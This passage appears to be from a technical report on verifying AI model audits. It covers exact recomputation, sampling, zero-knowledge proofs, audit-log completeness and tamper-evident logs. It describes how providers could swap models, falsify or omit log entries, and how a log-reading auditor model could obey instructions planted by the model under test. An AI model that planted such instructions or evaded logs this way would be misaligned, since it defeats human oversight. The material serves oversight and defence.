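Karvonen and colleagues expected checkers to need some tolerance for rounding as long as providers use varied hardware and software. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, found that checkers don't need this tolerance if the provider records enough. On NVIDIA GPUs, repeated runs matched bit for bit once Cankaya fixed the GPU type, exact weights, software versions, split across GPUs and batch size. Only the batch size changes from moment to moment, and the provider can record it as one whole number per step. Some programs for compressed models were exceptions because they add numbers in whatever order they arrive. Among the models tested, only Kimi-K2-Thinking remained unpredictable for this reason, while another model became repeatable after a change of program.

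Cankaya, who works at MIRI, also wrote software that imitates the GPU's rounding on an ordinary processor. In tests with the four-billion-parameter Qwen3-4B on four types of GPU, the software matched every intermediate value compared. Qwen3-4B is small and has a simpler design than most frontier models, and the method has not yet been demonstrated on a full-scale model. Rerunning the model on the same type of GPU is the safer plan for now.

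The two positions are compatible because they concern different situations. Karvonen and colleagues had in mind a customer comparing many hosts, while an audit can have one reserved server and a provider that keeps records. Exact matching is the better standard for such an audit because it gives a clear pass or fail and leaves a cheating provider no margin in which to hide a slightly altered model.

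Recomputation still requires the weights, so if the auditor can't have them, it has to run in a second enclave or on the machines of a third party the provider trusts. The checker should first hash the weights and compare the hash with the manifest. It should not reuse the original enclave's loading program, since a faulty program could load the same wrong model both times and produce a perfect match.

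Karvonen and colleagues also tested a variant in which the provider supplies compressed fingerprints of the model's activations. Two tokens of output were enough to detect that the model had been compressed to four bits. But the fingerprints don't prove that the right model generated the text, because a dishonest provider could write any text it liked, run the right model over it and submit genuine fingerprints.

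### How many answers to check

Checking every answer is unnecessary if the auditor picks a random sample. If a provider substitutes a share p of the answers, the chance that n random checks find at least one is

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

For p = 1% and n = 300, the chance of finding none is 0.99³⁰⁰ = 4.9%, so P is about 95%. The size of the whole test hardly matters as long as it is much larger than the sample. Rarer substitution requires more checks:

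| Number of checks | Chance of catching 1% substitution | Chance of catching 0.1% substitution |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 10% |
| 300 | 95% | 26% |
| 1,000 | 99.996% | 63% |
| 3,000 | Almost 100% | 95% |

The calculation assumes, among other things, that the provider can't predict the sample. The provider must commit to all the answers before the auditor chooses the sample at random. If the provider knew the sample beforehand, it could run the right model for those 300 questions and another for the rest.

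The sample must also come from a complete list of conversations. If a provider can leave a conversation out of the record, checking the others won't reveal a problem in the missing one. The numbered messages described earlier prevent such omissions within one audited session, but they don't stop the provider from running sessions that nobody records.

Each check has to recognise a substituted answer every time. If it does so only half the time, 300 checks have a 1 − 0.995³⁰⁰ = 78% chance of catching 1% substitution, and the auditor needs about 600 to get back to 95%. False alarms are just as damaging. A check that wrongly fails 1% of honest answers has a 95% chance of failing an honest provider at least once in 300 checks. This is a strong practical reason to use exact matching.

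If 1% or more of the answers had been substituted, the probability of a clean result would have been at most 5%. This is not the same as a 95% chance that the right model answered everything.

In a test of 1,000 questions, a provider might replace only the five answers that would reveal a dangerous ability. A random sample of 300 answers would miss all five about 17% of the time. The auditor should check every answer to the critical questions and sample the rest.

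For a test of this size, it would be simpler to check everything than to take a sample. Cankaya estimates that the raw calculation for 3,200 exchanges of 6,000 tokens each, with a model that uses 100 billion parameters per token, would take about three server processors one day. Imitating the GPU's rounding would multiply that by at least ten. Sampling is essential for long agent tests and for the millions of answers a public service gives.

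### Zero-knowledge proofs

If the provider refuses to let anyone else run the model, it could in principle supply a zero-knowledge proof, a mathematical proof that a statement is true which reveals nothing beyond the statement. The proof would show that the provider knows weights matching a given commitment, and that a model of a given design with those weights produces a particular answer to a particular question. The auditor can check the proof without having the weights or trusting the provider's hardware.

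Creating such a proof takes far more work than running the model. zkLLM, a system from 2024, needed 803 seconds on one A100 GPU to prove a single pass of a 13-billion-parameter Llama model, after spending 986 seconds on the commitment. Karvonen and colleagues repeat an estimate that proving a 2,000-token answer this way would take about 18 days. That estimate assumes a separate proof for each token. But according to MIRI, the 803 seconds covered a pass over 2,048 tokens, and one pass is enough to check a finished answer. The cost per answer is then closer to 13 minutes, and 300 spot checks would take

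300 × 803 s ≈ 67 hours

on one GPU. That is affordable for an audit, though not for a public service that wants to prove every answer.

Frontier models are much larger. MIRI notes that zkLLM's proving time grew roughly with the square root of model size. If that trend held, a model 100 times larger would take ten times as long, or about four weeks of GPU time for 300 checks. This estimate extrapolates well beyond the model sizes tested and leaves out the extra memory a larger model would need.

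Recent systems are faster or simpler, but have not obviously reached larger models. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) reports results for models with 0.125 to 13 billion parameters. Its main proving work took 131 seconds for the largest model with 512 tokens, and checking took less than half a second. But it proves facts about how a model was trained, so its times aren't directly comparable with those for proving answers. *NanoZK* (2026) proves answers one layer at a time, so many machines can share the work, and the checker compares the commitment to the weights with the announced model. Its reported proof sizes are for layers up to 768 numbers wide, about a tenth of the width in the earlier data-allowance example.

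Another method needs less computation but keeps less secret. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), the provider commits to every intermediate value of the calculation, then opens a small part of the commitment. Committing took 5.8 milliseconds for a seven-billion-parameter model, while zkLLM took 388 seconds to generate a proof for one. But each proof from the lighter method is about 3.4 MB and contains actual weights and activations. Three proofs would exceed the 10 MB allowance in the earlier example, and 300 would take up about 1 GB.

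Zero-knowledge proofs have two further drawbacks for audits. Most systems require the provider to publish the model's design, including the number of layers, which many companies keep secret. The proofs also use whole numbers where GPUs use rounded decimals, so they cover a very close copy of the model, not the exact calculation that produced the answer. The copy's quality is almost the same, but it could produce a different token when two are nearly tied. MIRI considers it an open problem to reproduce GPU rounding inside a proof.

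### Network taps and later challenges

Recomputation needs a complete record of what the provider's machines did, and enclaves need chips that both sides trust. MIRI's proposal for low-trust compute verification tries to avoid relying on either the provider's records or a shared chip maker. It is a working draft by Cankaya, written with a treaty between rival states in mind, and nobody has yet built the whole system. It would work as follows:

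1. A network tap copies all traffic in and out of a group of AI servers, hashes it in blocks and signs the hashes.
2. The hashes go to both sides, but the traffic itself stays with the provider, which must store it or be able to recreate it.
3. The provider keeps a list that says which hashes belong to which answers, along with the details needed to repeat each run.
4. Weeks or months later, the verifier picks hashes at random.
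5. The provider supplies the matching traffic to an isolated room on its own premises. At least three computers from different suppliers, one trusted by each side and one by a third party, check the hashes and rerun the model.
6. If the computers agree, they release a short verdict and nothing else.

The machines that do the heavy calculation never receive the answer the provider claimed, so a compromised machine can't return the expected result without running the model. Missing traffic, or traffic that doesn't match its hash, counts as a failed challenge. If the rerun gives a different answer, the parties investigate, because the cause could be cheating, a wrong record or a technical fault.

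The design's main advantage for audits is that the tap records every exchange that crosses the cable, including those the provider would prefer to omit. Without it, a verifier doing spot checks would have to assume that the record was complete. The provider also commits to its traffic before it knows what the verifier will ask about.

This design requires a good deal of physical security. Guards and sensors have to make sure that no other cable, radio link or power line carries data around the tap. The verifier's own computers sit in a room with the provider's secrets, where leaking even a few bits could matter. A deliberate error that blocks a verdict would leak one bit, so the parties would have to limit how many errors they tolerate. MIRI's target is to keep the price below 10% of that of the monitored hardware, and ideally below 1%.

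This is too elaborate for a two-week test by a non-profit. An ordinary audit could apply the central idea with less work by recomputing a random sample of the enclave's signed answers after the test, though it would still rely on the enclave's chip.

### The model the public receives

Even a flawless identification covers only the model in the audit, and customers may get a different one. Cai and colleagues describe how a provider could recognise likely test questions, send them to the genuine model and use a cheaper one for everybody else. Karvonen and colleagues similarly describe a provider that behaves correctly only when the temperature is zero, because checkers tend to use that setting. What customers get may also differ for innocent reasons, such as an update, a new filter or a compressed version used at busy times.

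The provider can attach the manifest's hash to every public answer and sign both. Customers would then notice a change of model, unless the provider attached a false hash. Running the public service in attested enclaves would come closer to proving which model is in use, and *Attestable Audits* proposes a way to show users this evidence. But the provider would have to accept the slowdown of confidential mode on all its traffic, not just during an audit.

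Spot checks on public traffic are a reasonable compromise. The provider would commit to each day's answers, and an auditor would select 300 at random to be recomputed with the audited weights. Since the sample would contain customers' private messages, the check should run inside an enclave that releases only a pass or fail result. If all 300 answers matched, that would be good evidence that less than 1% of the day's recorded answers came from another model. The check would not cover answers the provider left out of the record.

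Auditors can test for such omissions by opening ordinary accounts, sending ordinary questions and later demanding that the provider produce those exchanges from its record. They can also apply the statistical tests, this time with a reliable reference. If the parties have kept the audited model for disputes, an enclave could use it to score the public answers with a method like *API-TAIL* and release only the number of suspicious answers. The accounts must look like those of real customers, and the questions should not come from the secret test set.

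When the public model changes, the manifest helps the auditor decide what to test again. If the provider switches to a new type of GPU, the auditor may need to recompute only a small sample of answers. A new adapter or system prompt can change how the model responds to dangerous requests, so the auditor should repeat the safety tests before anyone applies the old result to the new model.

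## Deciding what the audit log records and who keeps it

An auditor can detect a swapped model by recomputing an answer, but only if someone recorded the original answer. So the provider and the auditor have to agree before the test on which events the log must contain. They also have to agree on who keeps the log, because a full record of an audit contains both parties' secrets.

### What to record

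A log can mention every event and still be of little use. *Auditable Agents* (2026) gives the example of an AI agent that calls a database. If the log notes the call but omits the query and the data that came back, nobody can later work out what the agent did. An evaluation log should cover at least the following events, in enough detail for a stranger to reconstruct them:

| Event | What to record | Question it can settle |
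|---|---|---|
| Identities and approvals | Who or what acted, under which key, and the hash of the code or plan that each side approved | Did both sides agree to this run? |
| Versions | Hashes of the model's manifest and of the test | Which model took which test? |
| Machine checks | Every attestation report in full, with its nonce, including reports that failed | Was the enclave genuine when the questions arrived? |
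| Questions and answers | Encrypted text or a commitment to it, with the sampling settings and seed | What did the model answer, and can someone recompute it? |
| Agents' tool use | Tool, full arguments, result and exit code | What did the agent actually do? |
| Outgoing data | Recipient, type of signal, size and remaining allowance | Could weights or questions have left? |
| Configuration changes | Old and new values, and who approved the change | Did the conditions change halfway through? |
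| Errors and aborted runs | The start of every run, then its end or the reason it stopped | Did anyone discard an inconvenient run? |

If the software writes a log entry only when a run finishes, either side could stop a run that was going badly and leave no record of it. The software should write one entry before the first question and another at the end, so that a start entry with no matching end entry shows that a run was stopped.

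*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* also proposes that developers log an agent's reasoning, including the plans it rejected. This would help an auditor understand why the agent acted as it did. But a provider may treat the reasoning as a trade secret, so it belongs in the encrypted part of the log.

The following entry, with invented and shortened values, records a model under test running some code:

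| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Entry number | 418 |
| Time | 3 March 2026, 14:07:22 UTC, accurate to 2 seconds |
| Session | Attestation report c91d…40 |
| Writer | Enclave's logging program, key 6e0b…12 |
| Actor | Model under test, manifest 52fa…9b |
| Approval | Test plan 3, hash a07e…c5, signed by provider and auditor |
| Event | Tool call, completed |
| Cause | Entry 417, the model's answer to question 112 |
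| Tool | Code runner, version 2.1 |
| Arguments | Commitment 1d9a…77; encrypted text, 1,204 bytes |
| Result | Exit code 0; commitment e4b0…3c; encrypted text, 2,140 bytes |
| Charge to the auditor's data allowance | 3,344 bytes; 6,310,442 bytes left |
| Previous entry | Hash 77f2…08 |
| Signature | 3a5c…e1 |

The entry names its writer separately from its actor because trust in a record depends on who wrote it and who could change it, as *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) argues. An action's arguments, such as an email's recipient, also matter, but the paper notes that a current IETF draft on agent identity leaves them out of its seven minimum fields for audit records.

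### Events that nobody recorded

Hashes and signatures protect the entries that exist. If the log keeper never writes an entry, the rest of the log still verifies perfectly.

Zhao gives a short proof that no analysis of a log alone can establish that the log is complete. Suppose an agent sends three emails, the third without the required approval, and the operator, who controls the log, omits the third. The log is then identical to that of an agent that sent only the first two. Any method that reads only this log must give the same result in both cases, so it can't safely conclude that every email had approval. One reliable record of an unapproved email is enough to disprove that claim, provided the list of approvals is complete.

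In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested a harness, the program that runs an AI agent and writes its log. They made it falsify the log in 28 runs, by leaving out a reply from the model in 14 and inventing a sentence in the other 14. The harness also kept a hash chain, in which each entry contains the hash of the one before, and the chain still verified in all 28 runs.

Entries also go missing without fraud. SWE-agent, a widely used harness, left tool calls out of its records in 19 of 28 runs with GPT-5.5. It rejected replies that contained several calls or an invalid argument, and logged neither the replies nor the rejections. Dai and colleagues also examined 16 agent frameworks and found that none kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the framework.

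Four methods can reveal some of the missing entries:

| Method | How it reveals a gap | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Logging at a point that all traffic must pass | The gateway writes an entry before it forwards each message | Traffic that takes another route; omissions by a dishonest gateway |
| Sequence numbers | A jump from 7 to 9 shows that entry 8 is missing | Events that never got a number; losses at the end |
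| Matching two independent logs | An event appears in one log but not the other | Events that neither log contains |
| Comparison with compute use | The machine worked longer than the logged answers explain | Small omissions |

In an enclave, the obvious place to log is the approved program that carries every message to and from the model. Both sides can read its code, and the enclave's measurement covers it. The rest of the enclave must be unable to send data except through this program. Dai and colleagues enforced a similar rule with network settings that allowed outside connections only through a logging program, and no other outside connection succeeded in 84 runs.

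How well sequence numbers work depends on how entries are lost. Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, took complete logs of AI agents and simulated different kinds of loss. One method used gaps in the numbering to estimate a range for the total number of actions. The range contained the true total in 94% of simulations when entries were lost independently of one another, but in none when they were lost in blocks of twelve. The method also failed in nearly every simulation in which 5% of actions bypassed the gateway that assigned the numbers. Numbering each action before it takes place and ending the log with a signed total can remove some of this guesswork.

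The best evidence is for comparing two logs. Dai and colleagues kept a second log outside the harness that recorded traffic to and from the model, programs started, and files changed. Checking each log against the other caught all 28 falsified records. In a later test, with the rules fixed in advance, this method caught 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records.

Another experiment used a harness that reported failed software tests as passes, both in its own record and to the model. The log of model traffic therefore contained the false results too, but the separately logged exit codes exposed them in all 11 runs that had a failure to hide. The experiments covered only five harnesses and tasks of at most seven minutes, but they are good evidence for logging an agent's actions separately from its words.

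An independent party needs to keep the second log. Dai and colleagues checked their log against the model provider's stored copies of 708 calls, and the two matched byte for byte. In a double-blind evaluation, the provider must not have such copies, because they would contain the test questions. The auditor's signed messages can serve as the second log for questions and answers. For tool calls, the sandbox that runs the tools can keep a separate log, although a flaw in the enclave could affect both logs.

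Two incomplete logs can even give an estimate of what both missed, using a method that ecologists use to count animals. Suppose a network log contains 240 actions, the final state of the files shows 180, and 150 appear in both. If each log misses actions independently of the other, the estimated total is

240 × 180 / 150 = 288.

The two logs together contain 270 different actions, so about 18 appear in neither. In Theodoro's live test, which repeatedly crashed the logging components, an average of 6.8% of actions appeared in no log. The estimated range contained the true total in 269 of 277 valid runs, or 269 of 300 if the 23 runs excluded for technical faults count as failures.

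But the method can fail without warning. In one simulation, the logs lost somewhat more of the actions that left no trace in the final state, and the success rate fell to 19%. Someone hiding an action would try to keep it out of both logs, so the estimate is suitable for accidental loss but not for fraud.

MIRI includes resource accounting among its defences against hidden work. Suppose the log lists 1,000 answers of 500 tokens each, and the machine produces 100 tokens per second. The answers should take 5,000 seconds. If the GPUs were busy for 7,000 seconds, someone has to explain the other 2,000. But if the machine's speed varies by 10%, 500 seconds of extra work could go unnoticed, which is enough for 100 more answers.

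A gap in the records does not prove cheating, whichever method finds it. Zhao recommends reporting a lost log as a record-keeping failure in its own right and leaving open the question the log would have answered.

### Crashes and heavy load

When a program saves an entry, the operating system often keeps it in memory for a while before writing it to disk. If the power fails in between, the entry disappears, even though the program has already reported success. Beshane (2026), in *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System*, describes a logging system whose signed receipts state whether the entry has reached the disk. Tests with four parallel workers on an Apple M4 Pro show what the guarantee costs:

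| Mode | Median delay | Entries per second | What a crash can lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buffered | 0.14 ms | 27,193 | Recent entries, including some with receipts |
| Synchronised with the disk | 16 ms | About 240 | Only entries without receipts, if the disk works as specified |

A hundredfold slowdown could be a serious problem for a busy public service, but not for most audits. At 240 entries per second, writing 10,000 entries takes about 42 seconds. In an audit, each answer should therefore be released only after its log entry has been written to disk.

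Beshane's system stops if a write fails, because continuing would leave a gap in the log's numbering. After a restart, it discards an unfinished last entry but will not open a log with a gap or a damaged entry further back. If a client repeats a request after getting no reply, the system returns the original decision and receipt without making a second entry. The system cannot detect that someone has replaced the whole log with an older copy, but a client can if it kept a receipt issued after that copy was made.

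The enclave should encrypt each log entry with a public key whose private key is stored elsewhere, and send a copy to outside storage before it releases the answer. If the log were only on the enclave's own disk, a crash would destroy the disk's keys and leave the log unreadable.

Logs can also lose entries under heavy use. In *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, Jing (2026) measured how many records were lost when several programs wrote to the same log at once. Two writers lost 9.66% of the records, four lost 21.93% and eight lost 31.32%. The same system recorded every event when events arrived one after another, so a rehearsal under light load would not have revealed the problem. Allowing only one writer at a time and forcing each write to disk ended the losses in tests with up to eight writers, but each write took about 4.5 times as long. Jing also found that the software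 skipped damaged lines without warning when reading the log, so an auditor should count the entries after a rehearsal under full load.

### Keeping the log secret

A complete log contains the auditor's questions and scoring rules, along with the provider's system prompt and filter settings. Hurel and colleagues rate the risk of accidental exposure as high for evaluation data and results, which can reveal a model's known weaknesses and defences.

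Recording only a hash of the text does not necessarily keep the text secret. Suppose the provider can read the hashes and suspects that the auditor uses 20 standard phrasings to ask about 5,000 chemicals. An ordinary computer can hash all 100,000 possible questions in about a second, and any match with a logged hash reveals a question the auditor asked. Beshane gives the same warning about fields with few possible values.

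The remedy is the long random number that a commitment includes, called a salt:

commitment = SHA-256(salt ‖ question).

With a secret 256-bit salt, the provider would have to try 2²⁵⁶ salts for each possible question, which is impossible in practice. Every entry needs its own salt, because if all entries shared one, repeated questions would have identical commitments, and revealing the salt to settle one dispute would expose every other question to guessing.

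A signature on the unencrypted question has the same weakness as a plain hash, since anyone with the public key can test guesses against it. Signatures and entry hashes that the provider can read should therefore cover the commitment instead of the text. The length of an encrypted answer can also suggest a refusal, because refusals are often short. Padding the answers to a few standard lengths hides most of the differences in length.

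The provider's weights could also leak through the log, for example in an "error message" that only the auditor can decrypt. Log entries should therefore have fixed formats, and any text the auditor can read should count towards the auditor's data allowance, as in the sample entry.

### A language model that reads the records

Encryption also makes a log harder to inspect. An outsider with a legitimate question about it would normally have to see the contents. In the "auditor in a box" proposal of July 2026, a language model inside an enclave reads the confidential records instead. The model's weights are public, so both sides can examine it. Applied to an audit log, the process would be:

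1. Both sides sign a plan that lists the permitted questions, the steps and the form of the findings.
2. The provider encrypts its records so that only the enclave can read them.
3. The auditor asks a question, such as whether any run used an unapproved tool.
4. The enclave checks the question against the plan, and the language model searches the records.
5. A simple program releases only the agreed finding, which could be a single yes or no.

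If the model wrongly flags something, the accused side can appeal by submitting evidence or suggesting another question that would clear them. A public list of rejected appeals exposes anyone who keeps submitting slightly changed appeals until one is accepted.

In an existing prototype's example, a company learns what share of a user's conversations concern work without seeing the conversations. The developers say the demonstration is not secure because anyone can sign in as either party.

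The language model is the weakest part of the proposal. It can misread a record or follow instructions hidden in one, and because its weights are public, a cheater can practice the attack on a private copy. Audit logs are especially vulnerable to this because the model under test wrote much of the text and could plant instructions itself. The proposal is to choose among several language models at random and let each side add a secret filter, which would make an attack harder but wouldn't rule it out.

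Small findings also add up, since 20 yes-or-no answers can distinguish about a million possibilities. The enclave can't search records it never receives. The proposal suggests that a human evaluator with access to the company return from time to time to check that the records still come from the company's live systems.

The method is most useful for questions about meaning, such as whether a transcript contains signs of deception. An ordinary program can count outgoing bytes or find an unapproved tool more reliably.

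### Who holds the log and for how long

The parties don't all need to read the same parts of the log. One workable arrangement gives a neutral keeper an encrypted copy of everything and divides the reading rights:

| Part of the log | Who can read it | When to delete it |
|---|---|---|
| Entry numbers, times, commitments, signatures, approvals and attestation reports | Provider, auditor and keeper | When nobody relies on the audit result any longer |
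| Questions, answers, tool use and scores | Auditor | After the dispute period, or later if the test is still in use |
| System prompt, filter settings and other provider secrets | Provider | After the dispute period |

The keeper should also store the manufacturers' certificates and revocation lists from the day of the test, because anyone checking an attestation report years later will need them. Encrypting each run with a separate key lets its owner show one run to a referee without opening the others. An owner might claim to have lost a key to avoid an awkward disclosure, so the keeper needs a sealed copy of each key that it can open only under the dispute procedure.

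People whose actions appear in the log should not administer it. Jing cites two controls from SP 800-53, the security catalogue of the US standards institute NIST. AC-5 covers separation of duties, and AU-9 covers protecting audit information from unauthorised changes and deletion. The catalogue is aimed at US federal systems, so a private audit has to follow it only if a contract or another rule requires it.

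Access should end on a fixed date, and the log should record each time someone reads the material. Hurel and colleagues describe how a contractor that worked on Anthropic's models left fine-tuning guidance in an openly accessible folder. They found no evidence of misuse, but an intruder could have kept returning to the folder.

Removing an entry from a linked log breaks the link to the next entry. The parties can instead destroy the entry's encrypted text, key and salt, and leave the commitment in place. This keeps the links verifiable, and without the salt, no one can use the commitment to confirm a guess about the deleted text. A new entry should record the deletion.

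### Logging rules in Europe and the unfinished standards

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to allow automatic recording of events throughout their lifetime. High-risk uses include recruitment, credit assessment and law enforcement. This requirement applies to the system itself, so it doesn't cover what a provider and an auditor should log during an outside evaluation. A general-purpose model is also not high-risk just because it is powerful. Zhao notes that Article 12 does not specify which records would settle a particular claim.

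The duty is not yet in force. Mondaq reports that an amendment of July 2026 moved the start date for stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI built into regulated products, the date is 2 August 2028. According to the recitals of *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), compliance was harder than expected partly because technical standards were prepared late.

The Act also exempts systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research, according to the amended text published by the law firm Osborne Clarke (2026). A dedicated research model might qualify, but a provider would struggle to claim the exemption for a model it also sells.

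Two logging standards are close to completion. ISO/IEC 24970 will set common requirements for logging events in AI systems, and Zhao reports that it reached a late stage of approval as a final draft on 28 August 2026. iTeh Standards' *prEN ISO/IEC 24970* gives June 2027 as the planned publication date for the European version. A separate European standard, prEN 18229-1, is linked to the AI Act, and iTeh Standards' *prEN 18229-1* lists it for May 2027. Both standards cover AI systems in general, so an audit agreement will still need its own list of events and fields after they are published.

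## Making changes to the log detectable

Whoever keeps the log can still change it. For example, someone with access to the storage might delete an entry because it records an answer that embarrasses the provider. Encryption would not prevent this, because people can delete files they cannot read. The parties need several layers of protection, beginning with the storage itself.

### Write-once storage and separate administrators

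Some storage devices do not allow data to be overwritten or erased. Schneier and Kelsey, in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, point out that cryptography can only reveal a deletion, and that preventing one takes hardware such as a write-once disk or a printer. They cite Cliff Stoll, who connected a printer to a networked computer to get a record that no intruder could erase.

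The separation of duties described earlier adds a second barrier, since nobody can then falsify a result and delete the evidence alone.

But two people can cooperate, and anyone with a key to the storage room can replace the whole disk with an edited copy. A remote auditor would receive a log from a write-once disk whether that disk was the original or the copy. In *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (2009), Crosby and Wallach objected that the security of write-once devices depends on their correct operation. They wanted to require the log keeper to prove its good behaviour.

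### A chain that its keeper can rebuild

The hash chain from the five-message example goes part of the way. Written as a formula, each link is

hₙ = SHA-256(hₙ₋₁ ‖ entry n).

If someone edits entry 418, its hash, h₄₁₈, changes and no longer matches the value stored in entry 419. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) tested a chain on a log of 10,000 simulated agent actions by editing or deleting an entry at ten different positions. The chain exposed the change at nine positions but missed changes to the last entry, because no later entry held its hash.

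However, the formula contains no secret, so a keeper who edits entry 418 can recompute h₄₁₈, put it into entry 419, recompute h₄₁₉ and continue to the end. An ordinary computer can do this for 10,000 entries in about a second, and the new chain will have no inconsistencies.

Signatures make rewriting the log harder, because a keeper who changes entries that the enclave signed also needs the enclave's private key. It also helps if the auditor keeps a copy of a single hash. If the auditor recorded h₅₀₀ at noon, the keeper can't change any of the first 500 entries without producing a different h₅₀₀. But someone could steal the signing key, and the noon hash doesn't protect entries written after noon.

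### Keys that last for one entry

A stolen signing key normally lets the thief forge old entries as easily as new ones. Forward security protects the old entries by changing the key after each one. Ma and Tsudik, in *A New Approach to Secure Logging*, credit Bellare and Yee, who proposed the idea for audit logs in 1997. Schneier and Kelsey (1999), in *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics*, describe a version that needs little computing power. The logging machine starts with a secret key A₀, which it shares with a trusted machine elsewhere. For each entry n, it does the following:

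1. It computes the chain hash hₙ.
2. It uses the current key Aₙ to compute an authentication code for hₙ, and stores the code with the entry.
3. It derives the next key with a one-way function: Aₙ₊₁ = hash("Increment Hash", Aₙ).
4. It erases Aₙ.

An intruder who takes over the machine after entry 500 finds only A₅₀₁. To change entry 418 without detection, the intruder would need A₄₁₈, and nobody can run the hash function backwards to get it. The trusted machine still has A₀, so it can derive every key in turn and check every code.

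The scheme also controls who can read the log. The machine encrypts each entry with a separate key, which it derives from Aₙ and the entry's type. The trusted machine can therefore give an investigator the key to entry 418, which lets them read the entry but not alter it.

The scheme is another reason to keep the logging program inside the enclave. If it ran outside the enclave, its operator could secretly keep A₀ and later rewrite the entire log.

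Forward security doesn't protect entries written after a break-in, because the intruder then has the current key. The intruder can also delete entries from the end of the log. Suppose the trusted machine last received a copy at entry 400, and the intruder deletes entries 450 to 500. Writing a new entry 450 would require the erased key A₄₅₀, so the log has to end at entry 449, but the trusted machine has no way to check whether later entries ever existed. Schneier and Kelsey's logs end with a closing entry, so a missing closing entry is a warning, though a crash would also leave the log without one.

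Ma and Tsudik describe another attack, which works if the auditor checks only the newest authentication code. An auditor might do this because each chain hash depends on all the earlier entries. An intruder with A₅₀₁ can edit entry 418, rebuild the chain and write an entry 501 with a valid code, which will pass the check. The codes on entries 418 to 500 will no longer match, so the auditor should check every code.

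Ma and Tsudik's scheme combines all the codes into one and erases the separate codes, so an intruder can't remove the last few entries without detection. The drawback is that checking one entry requires checking the whole log.

The trusted machine is also a problem in an audit because it knows A₀ and can therefore forge any entry. The provider and the auditor would each object to the other running it. *Logcrypt* (Holt and Seamons, 2005) uses public-key cryptography to separate writing the log from verifying it, so anyone can check the entries without holding a secret that could forge them.

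### The Merkle tree

The hash that the auditor noted at noon lets the auditor detect changes to earlier entries, even by a keeper who has every key, but checking entries against it can take a lot of data if the log is a chain. To show that entry 418 belongs to a chain ending in that hash, the keeper has to supply data for every entry in between. Crosby and Wallach estimate that a chain of 80 million events might need 800 MB of data to prove that it contains one of them, while their tree needed 3 KB.

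The best-known logs of this kind protect the web's certificates. Certificate Transparency is a system of public logs in which website owners can look for certificates that an authority issued without their permission. Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, set out its second version, RFC 9162, which replaced RFC 6962. They note that the same mechanism could log any kind of data. It builds the tree from two formulas:

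leaf hash = H(0x00 ‖ entry)

node hash = H(0x01 ‖ left hash ‖ right hash)

H is a hash function such as SHA-256, and 0x00 and 0x01 are single bytes that distinguish leaves from the nodes above them. Without these bytes, someone could concatenate two hashes and present the result as a log entry, and its hash would match the node above the two hashes.

SHA-256 is too long to compute by hand, so this example replaces it with simple arithmetic:

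leaf = last two digits of (7 × entry + 3)

node = last two digits of (3 × left + right + 1)

The log contains four test scores: 12, 40, 85 and 31. The keeper later raises the third score from 85 to 95.

| Part of the tree | Original log | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| Leaf 1 (score 12) | 87 | 87 |
| Leaf 2 (score 40) | 83 | 83 |
| Leaf 3 (score 85, then 95) | 98 | **68** |
| Leaf 4 (score 31) | 20 | 20 |
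| Node above leaves 1 and 2 | 45 | 45 |
| Node above leaves 3 and 4 | 15 | **25** |
| Top | 51 | **61** |

In the original log, the node above leaves 3 and 4 is 3 × 98 + 20 + 1 = 315, which shortens to 15. The new score changes leaf 3, then the node above it, then the top, but not the left half of the tree. An auditor who had recorded the top value as 51 would now see 61.

Two digits are too few for real use, because the keeper could bring the top back to 51 by also changing the fourth score from 31 to 1. SHA-256 prevents this in practice.

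### Inclusion and consistency proofs

An inclusion proof shows that a log with a given top hash contains a given entry. To prove that the third score is 85, the keeper sends the auditor the hashes for the neighbouring leaf (20) and the left half of the tree (45). The auditor computes 98 from the score, then 15 from 98 and 20, and finally 51 from 45 and 15. The result matches the top hash, so the score is in the log.

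Four entries need two hashes, and each doubling of the log adds one more. A log of 1,048,576 entries (2²⁰) therefore needs 20 hashes, and with SHA-256 the proof takes up

20 × 32 bytes = 640 bytes.

A list of all the leaf hashes would take about 34 MB. The proof contains no other entry's text, but it includes the hash of a neighbouring entry, which is another reason to log salted commitments.

A consistency proof shows that a newer log begins with all the entries of an older one, unchanged and in the same order. When the example log had only two scores, its top was 45. To prove that the four-score log extends it, the keeper sends the value 15. The auditor computes 3 × 45 + 15 + 1 = 151, which shortens to 51. This matches the top of the four-score log, so the old log is intact as the left half of the new one. Other sizes need more hashes. In an example from Laurie and colleagues, proving that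 a seven-entry log extends a three-entry one takes four. The maximum for a log of n entries is log₂ n, rounded up, plus one, which is 21 hashes for the million-entry log.

The keeper regularly publishes a signed tree head containing the tree's size and top hash at a given time. The size matters because some systems, including Agent Flight Recorder, fill an uneven tree by repeating its last leaf. A log of three entries can then have the same top hash as a log of four in which the last entry appears twice. RFC 9162 handles uneven trees differently, so an auditor whose software follows the wrong rule could reject a valid log.

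### What the tree costs to run

Crosby and Wallach tested their tree with 80 million events, which they made by replaying four million events from their department's servers 20 times. It logged 1,750 events per second on one core of an Intel Core 2 Duo processor. Signing took 83% of the processor's time, and the rate would rise to 10,500 events per second if other machines did the signing.

The software produced 8,600 inclusion proofs per second for recent events, but only 32 per second for events from anywhere in the log, because it had to fetch old data from disk. The tree took up 13.6 GB on top of the 14.0 GB of events, nearly doubling the storage.

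Even this old hardware could log 10,000 entries in about six seconds, which would be fast enough for most audits. The test used the hash function SHA-1, but researchers have since made two different files with the same SHA-1 hash. A new system should use SHA-256 instead. Its proofs would be somewhat larger because SHA-256 hashes are 32 bytes long instead of 20.

Crosby and Wallach also found a way for the keeper to delete old entries and prove that it removed only the kinds the parties had agreed to delete. In one test, they deleted 98% of the events and 95% of the tree. The keeper can't produce proofs for tree heads from a deleted stretch, so the auditor should finish checking those tree heads before agreeing to the deletion.

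### One log, two versions

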